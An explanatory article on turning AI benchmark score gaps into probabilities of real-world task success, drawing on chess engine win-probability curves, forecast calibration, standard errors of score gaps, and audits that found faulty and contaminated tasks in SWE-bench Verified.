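# Translating benchmark score gaps into probabilities of real-world task success

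## What would it mean to turn a benchmark score into a chance of success?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. Companies and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, and usually report the results as percentages, such as 80% for one system and 85% for another. People who plan to use one of these systems tend to want to know how likely it is to complete a particular piece of work. Chess already has a way to convert scores into probabilities. A chess program gives a position a score, and a curve fitted to millions of games converts that score into a probability of winning. Whether a gap between two benchmark scores can be converted in a similar way depends first on what a benchmark score measures.

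### What a score of 80% means

In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, each task is a problem that someone reported in a popular open-source Python project. The AI system gets the report and the project's code, and tries to fix the problem. A program then runs the project's tests, and the fix is accepted only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names these parts. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. An attempt, which the guide calls a "trial", is one try at a task. The grader is the program (as here), person or other AI model that decides whether an attempt succeeds. The harness is the software around the model that passes it the inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the result. Other writers call this a "scaffold" or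 even an "agent". A benchmark of this kind always scores a model and a harness together, and "system" below means the pair.

A system's success probability is its chance of completing a task in one attempt. If a system scores 80% on a benchmark, it has about an 80% chance of passing a task drawn at random from that benchmark, under the same grader and harness. That figure is an average across tasks and may not hold for any single one. As Anthropic points out, each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. A system can score 80% by always solving 80 tasks out of 100 and never solving the other 20, or by having an 80% chance on every task. The difference matters to someone who has one particular task to complete.

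Real results with similar averages can differ in this way too. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, tested 22 language models for NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, describes two sets of questions on which models averaged roughly 83%. One set consisted of word problems about small tables of data, the other of logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. Compared with the logical arguments, the models were more consistent from one try to the next on each table question, but their performance varied more across the table questions.

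Changing the grader or harness can also change the score substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader marked "96.12" as wrong because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Treating the 42% as the model's chance of success at this kind of work would have been wrong by a factor of more than two, mostly because of problems with the benchmark and harness.

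### Order, size and probability

We might say that system B is better than system A, that it is better by five points, or that it will finish a particular task seven times in ten. The first claim is about order, the second about the size of the gap, and the third about probability. People easily move from one to another, although they need quite different evidence.

Order is the easiest to establish, because many disturbances affect both systems similarly. If every task on a benchmark became harder by the same amount, both scores would fall and B would still lead. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several kinds of claim hold up, using about 30,000 attempts on nine benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools over many steps). Its reliability measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of observed differences that should persist on new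 tasks of the same sort. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models across harnesses. It was substantially lower for the scores themselves than for the ranking on all nine benchmarks. A leaderboard can therefore rank systems correctly even if their percentages would shift with a new batch of tasks.

The word "fresh" also leaves open which kind of accuracy is meant. Keller and colleagues separate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions it might have contained. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

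Neither kind of accuracy shows how often a model will succeed at real work. That also depends on what is usually called external validity. *Best Practice* (2026) defines this as whether results under test conditions carry over to real conditions. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Hardy and colleagues state that success on new benchmark-like tasks does not establish that a benchmark represents all real-world uses. A probability for a real task therefore requires evidence of external validity, which a more precise benchmark score does not provide.

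### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

The size of an improvement is hard to judge from percentage points alone, because the same five-point gain can remove a tenth of a system's failures (going from 50% to 55%) or half of them (going from 90% to 95%).

Statisticians often handle this by converting the chance of success to log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a 50% chance, positive above it and negative below it, and they have no upper or lower limit.

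| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.197 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.386 |
| 85% | 5.67 | 1.735 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.197 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.944 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.595 |

On this scale the step from 50% to 55% is 0.20, the step from 80% to 85% is 0.35, and the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75. The logistic curve goes the other way and turns log-odds x back into a probability p:

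p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The curve that converts log-odds to probability is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. A fixed increase in log-odds therefore adds many percentage points near 50% and hardly any near 100%. For example, the gap between 80% and 85% is 0.35 in log-odds. The same increase would raise a system from 50% to about 59%, but from 98% to only 98.6%.

Log-odds are also convenient because they can be added. A simple model gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty, and the log-odds of success are the ability minus the difficulty. A system of ability 2.0 facing a task of difficulty 0.6 has log-odds of 1.4, or a chance of about 80%. Keller and colleagues and Hardy and colleagues both analyse benchmark results with more elaborate versions of this model. One way to convert scores would be to measure the gap between two systems in log-odds on a benchmark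 and apply the same gap to real-world tasks. This assumes that one system's advantage over another is the same size on every kind of task, which the algebra doesn't guarantee.

### Calibration

Converting a benchmark score into a chance of success produces a probability, and we need a way to check whether such probabilities are accurate. Weather forecasters worked on this problem long before AI developers did. A single day's weather can't show whether a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was right, but a long run of such forecasts is wrong if it rains after only 40% of them. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

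A reliability diagram shows whether forecasts are calibrated. It groups them into bins by stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each bin. Calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal. Points below it mean that the probabilities were too high, according to a guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting something other than their honest opinion, and this one has that property. If the true chance of success is 70%, a forecast of q has an expected score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This is lowest at q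 = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. A forecast of certain success (q = 1) scores 0.30 on average.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system finishes five of ten tasks. Two forecasters, Ann and Ben, had each given a probability of success for every task beforehand.

| Tasks | Outcome | Ann's forecast | Squared error, each | Ben's forecast | Squared error, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | finished | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
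| 1 | not finished | 80% | 0.64 | 85% | 0.7225 |
| 1 | finished | 20% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 4 | not finished | 20% | 0.04 | 85% | 0.7225 |

Ann's squared errors add up to 1.6 over the ten tasks, so her Brier score is 0.16. She is perfectly calibrated, because the system finished four of the five tasks she put at 80% and one of the five she put at 20%. But she got the order of two tasks wrong, giving 80% to one that failed and 20% to one that succeeded.

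Ben made no ordering mistakes, since he gave every task the system finished a higher forecast than every task it didn't. But his Brier score is 0.36, far worse than Ann's and worse than the 0.25 he would have got by forecasting 50% for all ten tasks. His forecasts averaged 90%, while the system finished half the tasks. It finished none of the tasks he forecast at 85%, so those forecasts sit at zero in the reliability diagram, as far below the diagonal as possible.

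So perfect ranking is compatible with terrible calibration. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research makes the same point about the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well forecasts separate events from non-events, which doesn't detect whether forecasts are all too high or all too low. Ben's forecasts still hold more information than Ann's, and someone who knew his habits could relabel 95% as "yes" and 85% as "no" and be right every time. Brier reached a milder conclusion about 85 rain forecasts, in which the stated probabilities were related to the rain that fell but the forecaster needed to adjust his scale. A benchmark that ranks systems well may likewise provide useful information on a scale that needs adjusting. Adjusting it takes a long record of real outcomes, because even four successes in five attempts, like Ann's, are compatible with a true rate anywhere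 from about 28% to over 99%.

Calibration alone is not enough either. The person who says 50% ten times is calibrated too, but those forecasts don't help anyone choose which tasks to hand over. Brier reported a score equal to 0.095 on today's scale for ten forecasts of rain, while a constant forecast of 30%, the frequency with which it rained, would have scored a worse 0.21. (Brier's original scale ran to 2, so the figures in the paper are double these.) Using a benchmark score as the chance of success on every task is also a constant forecast. It is calibrated on the benchmark by construction, but it may not be on other tasks.

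### The same scores in a different workplace

How far off it can be depends on the task mix, meaning the kinds of task in a benchmark or a workplace and how often each occurs. In a hypothetical benchmark, 80% of the tasks are easy and 20% are hard. System A finishes 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, so it scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Systems B and C both score 85%, B by being better at hard tasks and C by finishing every easy one. All three are then used in an office where 40% of the tasks are easy and 60% are hard.

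| System | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Benchmark score | Success rate in the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 65% | 85% | 75% |
| C | 100% | 25% | 85% | 55% |

The systems, graders and harnesses are unchanged, but B's lead over A has grown from 5 points to 15, and C has gone from 5 points ahead of A to 5 points behind. Carrying the gap over in log-odds does no better. Adding 0.35 to A's log-odds in the office predicts a 68% success rate for a system that scored 85% on the benchmark, which is too low for B and much too high for C.

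Knowing the system's success rate on each kind of task would fix most of this problem. For system A in this office, forecasting 80% on every task earns an average Brier score of 0.28. Forecasting 60% on every task lowers it to 0.24, and forecasting 90% for easy tasks and 40% for hard ones lowers it to 0.18. The calculation is only a weighted average, but it relies on two assumptions that are built into the toy example. One is that the benchmark includes every kind of task found in the office. The other is that people can tell which tasks are hard for the system, which is doubtful. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST reports only a weak relationship between the difficulty ratings assigned by the question writers and how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

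Published results seldom include the information needed for the repair. Evaluators often report a single accuracy figure, which is 85% for both B and C.

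## How do chess engines turn an evaluation into a winning probability?

Chess engines, too, reduce a complicated situation to one number. These programs search through possible moves and replies and give each position a score, called its evaluation. Evaluations are measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, but most chess software displays them in pawns, so 150 centipawns appears as +1.50. A positive evaluation means an advantage, a negative one means a disadvantage, and 0.00 means equal chances. Converting an evaluation into a probability of winning takes a further step.

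### From pawns to probabilities

Traditional chess engines started from basic values for the pieces, such as 1 for a pawn and 3 for a knight, according to *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) by Ken Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who models human chess play. In those engines, an evaluation of +1.00 meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn.

Neural networks loosened that link. Stockfish, a free engine that dominates computer chess tournaments, began using a network to evaluate positions in 2020, and its developers removed the traditional handwritten evaluation in version 16.1. A network learns to judge positions as a whole, and nothing inside it has to correspond to the value of a pawn, so each retraining can stretch or shrink the scale of its evaluations.

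Stockfish developer Joost VandeVondele measured how the winning chances implied by the engine's scores changed over time. His note is reproduced in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) on Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions of Stockfish. In June 2020, Stockfish had a 50% chance of beating itself from a position that it scored at 113 centipawns. The score needed for the same chance had risen to 134 centipawns by April 2022 and 167 by July, so a score of 113 implied a lower chance of winning than it had two years earlier.

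The developers solved this by defining the unit by the chance of winning, though it is still called a pawn. Since version 15.1, an evaluation of +1.00 has meant that Stockfish has a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

### Building the curve

Stockfish's developers fit its model of wins, draws and losses to games that the engine plays against itself. They have many such games because they test proposed changes against the current version on a network called Fishtest. The refit of 1 September 2026, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), used 2,046,412 games between versions from the second half of August.

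The games used to fit the model were played under narrow conditions. Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model* describes an earlier refit that kept only games at one time control (60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move), on a single processor thread, between versions of almost equal strength. The 2026 refit also used only near-equal opponents, and all its games began from one collection of openings, chosen to give one side an advantage so that fewer games end in draws.

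A program then goes through the games and records each position's final result, move number, remaining material and evaluation, counting how often each combination occurs. Material is the sum of the traditional piece values, which is 78 when all the pieces are on the board. An example in Stockfish's instructions for the fitting scripts shows 668,132 drawn games for positions at move 1 with 78 points of material and an evaluation of 35. In the 2026 data, 26.7 million positions led to a win, 54.9 million to a draw and 27.5 million to a loss.

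The developers then fit a logistic curve to the counts:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/b))

Here x is the evaluation in the engine's internal units, and a is the evaluation at which the chance of winning is 50%. The parameter b sets how quickly that chance changes, with every extra b units of evaluation adding 1 to the log-odds of winning. Since the refit in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024), the fitting program has searched for the parameters that make the observed results most probable.

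Neither a nor b is the same throughout a game. When Stockfish first offered win, draw and loss figures, VandeVondele explained in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) that a score of +1 is more likely to win in the early middlegame than in a late endgame. The model originally used the move number to allow for this, and now uses the material count. If m is the material count divided by 58, the September 2026 formulas are, with rounded coefficients:

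a = −142.7m³ + 372.4m² − 340.7m + 415.2

b = 5.9m³ + 15.6m² − 30.6m + 69.6

An internal evaluation of 304 gives a 57% chance of winning with all the pieces on the board, 50% at a material count of 58, and 44% at 30.

The last step is to rescale. The developers use a material count of 58 as their reference point, which is what remains if each side has lost its queen and one pawn. There a is about 304 and b about 61. Multiplying the internal evaluation by 100 and dividing by 304 gives the centipawns that the user sees, and puts the 50% point at +1.00. The formula then gives the following chances at that material count:

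| Displayed evaluation | Internal units | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 152 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.05% | 54% |
| +1.00 | 304 | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% | 75% |
| +1.50 | 456 | 92.5% | 7.5% | under 0.01% | 96% |

The developers' own log reports a draw rate of 98.69% at 0.00, which matches the table.

### Draws

The curve gives only the chance of a win. That chance is only 0.7% in an equal position, where the evaluation is 0.00, because two copies of a very strong engine nearly always draw from there. Stockfish's source code shows that the engine calculates the chance of a loss by putting the evaluation into the same formula with its sign reversed, since one side's loss is the other side's win. The remaining probability is the chance of a draw.

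An evaluation of +1.00 therefore means a 50% chance of winning but an expected score of 75%, because chess awards half a point for a draw. A TalkChess forum user found almost the same split when the new scale came out, quoting a 49.7% win rate, a 50.3% draw rate and no losses in *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations*. The side that is ahead at +1.00 almost never loses, so a 50% chance of winning does not imply a 50% chance of losing.

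The curve is also very steep between +0.50 and +1.50, where the chance of winning rises from 7.5% to 92.5%. Going from +2.00 to +3.00 barely changes it.

### The same evaluation with human players

Lichess, a free chess website, uses a different curve for the games that its users play. With c for the evaluation in centipawns, the formula on Lichess's page about its accuracy measure simplifies to:

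Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c))

Lichess's formula gives 59% at +1.00. Lichess calls this a winning chance, but it behaves as an expected score, because it is 50% at 0.00 even though some games from there end in draws. The comparable Stockfish figure at +1.00 is 75%.

*Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), written by the curve's developer, explains where the curve came from. Lichess had been using an equation set by hand. The developer downloaded all of the site's games from June 2022, more than 87 million, and kept those with both players rated at least 2300 and a time control of eight minutes or longer. After removing games forfeited on time, among others, the developer fitted a single parameter to the remaining 75,000 data points.

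Most of the gap between 59% and 75% presumably comes from the players. People who are a pawn ahead often lose the advantage, while Stockfish seldom does. Stronger humans fall in between. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a post by the Lichess blogger jk_182, took about 4,500 recent tournament games and fitted the same type of logistic curve to those in which one player was rated over 2500 and the two ratings were less than 50 points apart. The fitted parameter was 0.007545, which gives 68% at +1.00. The curve overestimated results above about +3.00, where one based on the arctangent fit more closely.

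Part of the difference may come from a change of unit. The Lichess developer's work dates from July 2022, four months before Stockfish redefined the centipawn. If the evaluations of the June 2022 games used Stockfish's scale from that spring or summer, today's +1.00 equals 134 to 167 of the centipawns used to fit the Lichess formula, and the formula would give 62% to 65%. A change of unit can therefore make a conversion wrong even if people play the same way as before.

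Regan has studied how the slope of the curve changes with the players' rating. *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder* (2016) uses more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated within 10 points of 2000, a good club standard. The average score at each evaluation followed a logistic curve almost perfectly, and players who were a pawn ahead scored about 70%. But in *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), Regan observes that an extra pawn matters little to a beginner and is close to decisive for Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. A rating advantage of 150 points, by contrast, gives an expected score of about 70% at every level.

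So one has to decide whose curve to use, and Regan found no good general answer. The engine's own rating describes play that no human can match, and a fixed rating of 2000 suits neither beginners nor grandmasters. Using the player's own rating would have been circular, because Regan wanted to estimate players' strength from their moves. Someone converting a benchmark score faces a similar choice when the people who will work with the AI system differ in skill.

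### Predicting the result directly

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source engine that follows the approach of DeepMind's AlphaZero. It learns from games against itself, and its network estimates the game's result directly from the position, without first scoring the position in pawns. AlphaZero's network gave a single expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. Lc0 did the same until July 2019, when its developers began to train networks that give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

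Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* shows that positions with similar expected scores can have very different chances of a draw. In one drawn game from a computer championship, Stockfish evaluated every position from move 22 onward at 0.00, but Lc0's estimate of the chance of a draw stayed below 50% until move 50, with real winning chances for both sides. In another drawn game, Lc0 estimated a near-certain draw from early on. Both games had expected scores near 50%, but a player who needed to win would much prefer the kind of position in the first game.

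An engine that predicts the result directly still depends on playing conditions, in this case those of its training games. Lc0's training games include deliberate blunders, and the developers had to correct for these to get realistic probabilities. In version 0.30.0, Lc0 (2023) added settings that adjust the probabilities to the two players' ratings. The ratings refer to fast games, and users analysing slower ones should add 50 points for each doubling of thinking time. The adjustment is only partial, because the engine still finds tactical combinations that players at the chosen rating would miss. The same version introduced a display that follows Stockfish's convention, in which +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning.

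### Good moves with arbitrary numbers

An engine chooses a move by comparing evaluations, so only their order matters. Regan points out that a programmer could double every evaluation, or squash them into a narrow range, and the engine would play the same moves. Stockfish's refits, for example, change only the displayed numbers. An engine's strength is therefore no evidence that its numbers mean what they appear to mean, just as Ben's perfect ranking of tasks in the previous section did not make his probabilities accurate.

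Regan found it harder to convert one engine's evaluations into another's. Stockfish 7 and Komodo 10, another leading engine, each produced an almost perfect logistic curve on the same positions from games at the 2000 level, with Komodo's steeper by a factor of 1.046. If the engines differed only in their units, multiplying Komodo's evaluations by 1.046 would convert them into Stockfish's at every level of play. Despite these close fits, the ratio varied between 0.96 and 1.06 across levels, and Komodo's curve was shallower than Stockfish's for players rated 1750. Regan suspected that the engines disagree about the inferior moves that humans tend to make, and concluded that each engine, and each new version, would need its own fit.

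The relationship between skill and success isn't always S-shaped, either. Regan also took positions with two reasonable moves and plotted how often players at each rating found the better one. This is the chess result here that most resembles a benchmark task, because each position has a right answer and each player has a known level of ability. The plot looked like only the left half of a logistic curve, and the steepest point would have come at a rating of around 3500, far beyond any human. Fitting a full S-curve to such data would mean extrapolating its entire upper half.

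### How quickly the conversion expires

VandeVondele warned in 2022 that the model would need updating from time to time. The constant that divides the internal evaluation has since risen and fallen as the engine changed. The table below includes the refits already mentioned and those from Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025) and *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026), but omits some in between.

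| Refit | Old constant | New constant | Games used |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 328 | 345 | 3.4 million |
| Between January 2024 and March 2025 | 329 | 368 | 2.5 million |
| March 2025 | 372 | 377 | 2.6 million |
| January 2026 | 377 | 385 | 3.1 million |
| September 2026 | 385 | 304 | 2.0 million |

Three of the changes were modest. In January 2024, for example, the constant rose by about 5% after the developers added a second neural network to the engine. In September 2026 it fell by 21%, and positions the engine had shown at about +0.78 were now shown at +1.00.

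An old curve can give misleading probabilities. With the March 2025 parameters, an internal evaluation of 304 at a material count of 58 corresponds to a 26% chance of winning. On the September 2026 curve, the same evaluation corresponds to 50%. The game, the family of engines, the time control and the collection of openings had not changed in those eighteen months. A user with the old curve would still have been wrong by 24 percentage points, and the engine's ranking of moves would not have revealed the error.

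### What a conversion needs

The chess conversion works because five conditions hold:

1. Everyone agrees on the outcome. The rules of chess settle who has won, and nobody has to judge the quality of the victory. It still has to be clear whether the probability refers to winning or to the expected score, which at +1.00 differ by 25 points. On an AI benchmark a grader settles the outcome, and the CORE-Bench case showed how badly that can go.

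2. There are millions of observed outcomes. The 109 million positions behind the September 2026 curve overstate the evidence, since about 53 of them come from each game and share its result. Regan gives a similar warning about human games in University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025). Two million separate games remain, compared with about 30,000 attempts in the nine-benchmark study by Hardy and colleagues.

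3. The playing conditions are fixed. The documentation of Stockfish notes that very fast games produce fewer draws, and that against a weak opponent even a negative evaluation can end in a win. The harness, the time limit and the budget for computation play the same part for an AI system.

4. The positions in use resemble those in the fit. Stockfish's developers leave out positions with less than 17 points of material because including them made the curve less accurate elsewhere. The corresponding requirement for AI is a similar task mix, and the office example in the previous section showed two systems with equal benchmark scores ending up 20 points apart without it.

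5. Someone refits the curve regularly. For Stockfish this is cheap, because development produces a constant supply of finished games and the script that processed two million of them in September 2026 ran for about a minute. A company that switches to a new AI model has no such supply. It would first have to give the model real tasks and find out which of them it had completed.

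## What does a gap of a few points between two models mean?

Stockfish's developers can largely ignore luck because they fit their curve to two million games. AI benchmarks are much smaller. Suppose system A scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 tasks and system B scores 83%, so B solved 15 more tasks. Before converting that gap into anything else, we need to know whether B would also lead on another 500 tasks of the same kind.

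### How much could be luck

The standard error of a score is roughly how far it tends to fall from the score the system would get on an endless supply of similar tasks. For a score p on n tasks it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.8 points for A and 1.7 for B. If each system had faced its own random sample of tasks, the two errors would be independent and their squares would add up:

SE of the gap = √(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.83 × 0.17/500) ≈ 0.0245, or about 2.45 points

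The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so here it runs from −1.8 to +7.8 points. B is probably better, but A could still be slightly ahead.

In practice both systems usually attempt the same tasks, which helps. A task that both solve, or that both fail, does nothing to separate them, so what matters is how often they disagree. If B alone solves b tasks and A alone solves c, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. The same three-point gap can come from many disagreements or from few:

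| Only B solves | Only A solves | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 tasks | 68 tasks | 2.45 points | −1.8 to +7.8 |
| 48 tasks | 33 tasks | 1.8 points | −0.5 to +6.5 |
| 20 tasks | 5 tasks | 1.0 point | +1.1 to +4.9 |

The top row applies if A's success on a task has no bearing on B's, but real models' results are more alike than that. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb on many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap is about the same as that of a single score. For A and B that is 1.8 points, as in the middle row, so the gap must be about 3.5 points before the interval excludes zero. The bottom row would suit two versions of the same system, which tend to fail on the same tasks.

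*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) used public task-level results from SWE-bench Verified to compare the ten highest-scoring submissions pair by pair. Huang gave equal weight to each of the 12 software projects behind the tasks, and accepted a lead only if it was at least two points and its 95% interval excluded zero. Only 5 of the 45 pairs passed. In 39 the lead was too small or too uncertain, and in one the change of weights altered the result. After Huang corrected for making 45 comparisons, no interval excluded zero. The test is demanding because the top ten are close together and equal weighting makes a few tasks from small projects count for a lot. But people make these same comparisons when they choose between leading systems.

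### Related tasks and repeated runs

These calculations treat every task as independent evidence. But a system that handles one project's code well will probably do well on other tasks from that project, so 50 tasks from one project provide less evidence than 50 from different projects. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for such clusters, including when systems are compared task by task. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reports that Miller found the corrected standard error can be more than three times the simple one, and tripling the standard error reduces precision as much as removing eight-ninths of the tasks.

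Even a weak correlation between tasks in the same cluster can noticeably increase the standard error when the clusters are large. Clusters of m tasks each multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between B's advantage on one task and its advantage on another from the same cluster. In our example, twelve projects with about 42 tasks each and a correlation of only 0.05 would raise the standard error from 1.8 to 3.1 points.

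Scores also vary by luck because language models choose their words partly at random. The same system can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each of twelve configurations on SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Setting the models to pick the most probable word every time didn't remove the variation, because the software that runs them is not perfectly repeatable. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and led to different solutions.

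The standard errors above include this variation, as long as each system has run once. Averaging over repeated runs reduces it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that it takes about 9 runs to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Averaging can't remove the variation that comes from which tasks the benchmark contains, but Wang found that the variation between runs is usually the larger of the two when models are compared task by task.

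Published error bars often leave out some of these sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Near the top of the scale

A gap's position on the scale matters as well as its size, since a five-point gap is much larger in log-odds when it starts at 90% than at 50%. It is also easier to distinguish from luck. On 500 tasks, with independent samples, the gap between 90% and 95% has a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the gap between 50% and 55%. So if every task were sound, a five-point lead near the top would be good evidence of a large improvement.

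But benchmarks contain mistakes, and near the top these can make up much of what is left. Suppose that 30 of 500 tasks have broken tests that reject correct solutions. System A scores 90% and system B scores 93%. If neither passes any broken task, their results on the sound ones look very different:

| | A | B | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 tasks | 90% (50 failures) | 93% (35 failures) | 0.39 |
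| The 470 sound tasks | 95.7% (20 failures) | 98.9% (5 failures) | 1.42 |

B has three-quarters fewer real failures than A, but the reduction calculated from the published scores is less than a third. Suppose instead that B solves exactly as many sound tasks as A, but also passes 15 broken ones because it memorized the required answers during training. The published scores are again 90% and 93%, but B is no better at the work. No formula that uses only the two percentages can distinguish these cases.

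A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the best model scored 43.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when it came out in 2020, and that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which could account for up to two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that scores 90%. Lee adds that a suite of much longer tasks, from the research group METR, is also close to saturation.

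Models have since scored near the maximum on harder tests too. OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments; 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics problems; and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions that NIST used, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about 7 questions out of 198.

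A perfect score cannot be converted to log-odds because the odds are infinite. It also doesn't imply perfect reliability. A system that solves 100 out of 100 tasks could have a true failure rate of about 3%, or of one in ten thousand.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be a version of an older benchmark without the flawed tasks. OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and published the best 500 in August 2024. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

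OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
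| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a programmer who fixes the problem but gives the function a different name fails. Another task's description covers only one of three bugs that the original programmers fixed together, but its tests check for all three.

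The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but scores can't be corrected by assuming that nobody could pass them, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Under that assumption, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a system at 80.9% would already be solving almost 97% of the sound tasks. The 59.4% fault rate also can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, since OpenAI chose the 138 for being difficult. Those 362 may instead have tests that accept wrong solutions, because such tests are more likely to be found among tasks that models pass.

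Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, had earlier called the benchmark's error rate relatively low. Its later page, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the group's previous estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors. That would be 25 to 50 tasks, well below OpenAI's 82.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. If broken tasks were always impossible, no system could score much above 70%, so the leading system must be passing at least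 a third of them. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass.

### Training on the test

A model can also pass a broken task by drawing on memorized training data. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public code, which AI companies also use to train their models, an overlap known as contamination. OpenAI tested for it by having GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. In another case, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that the parameter existed.

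A model's ability to recite a fix doesn't show how much of its score comes from memory, but the effect could be large. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the top score.

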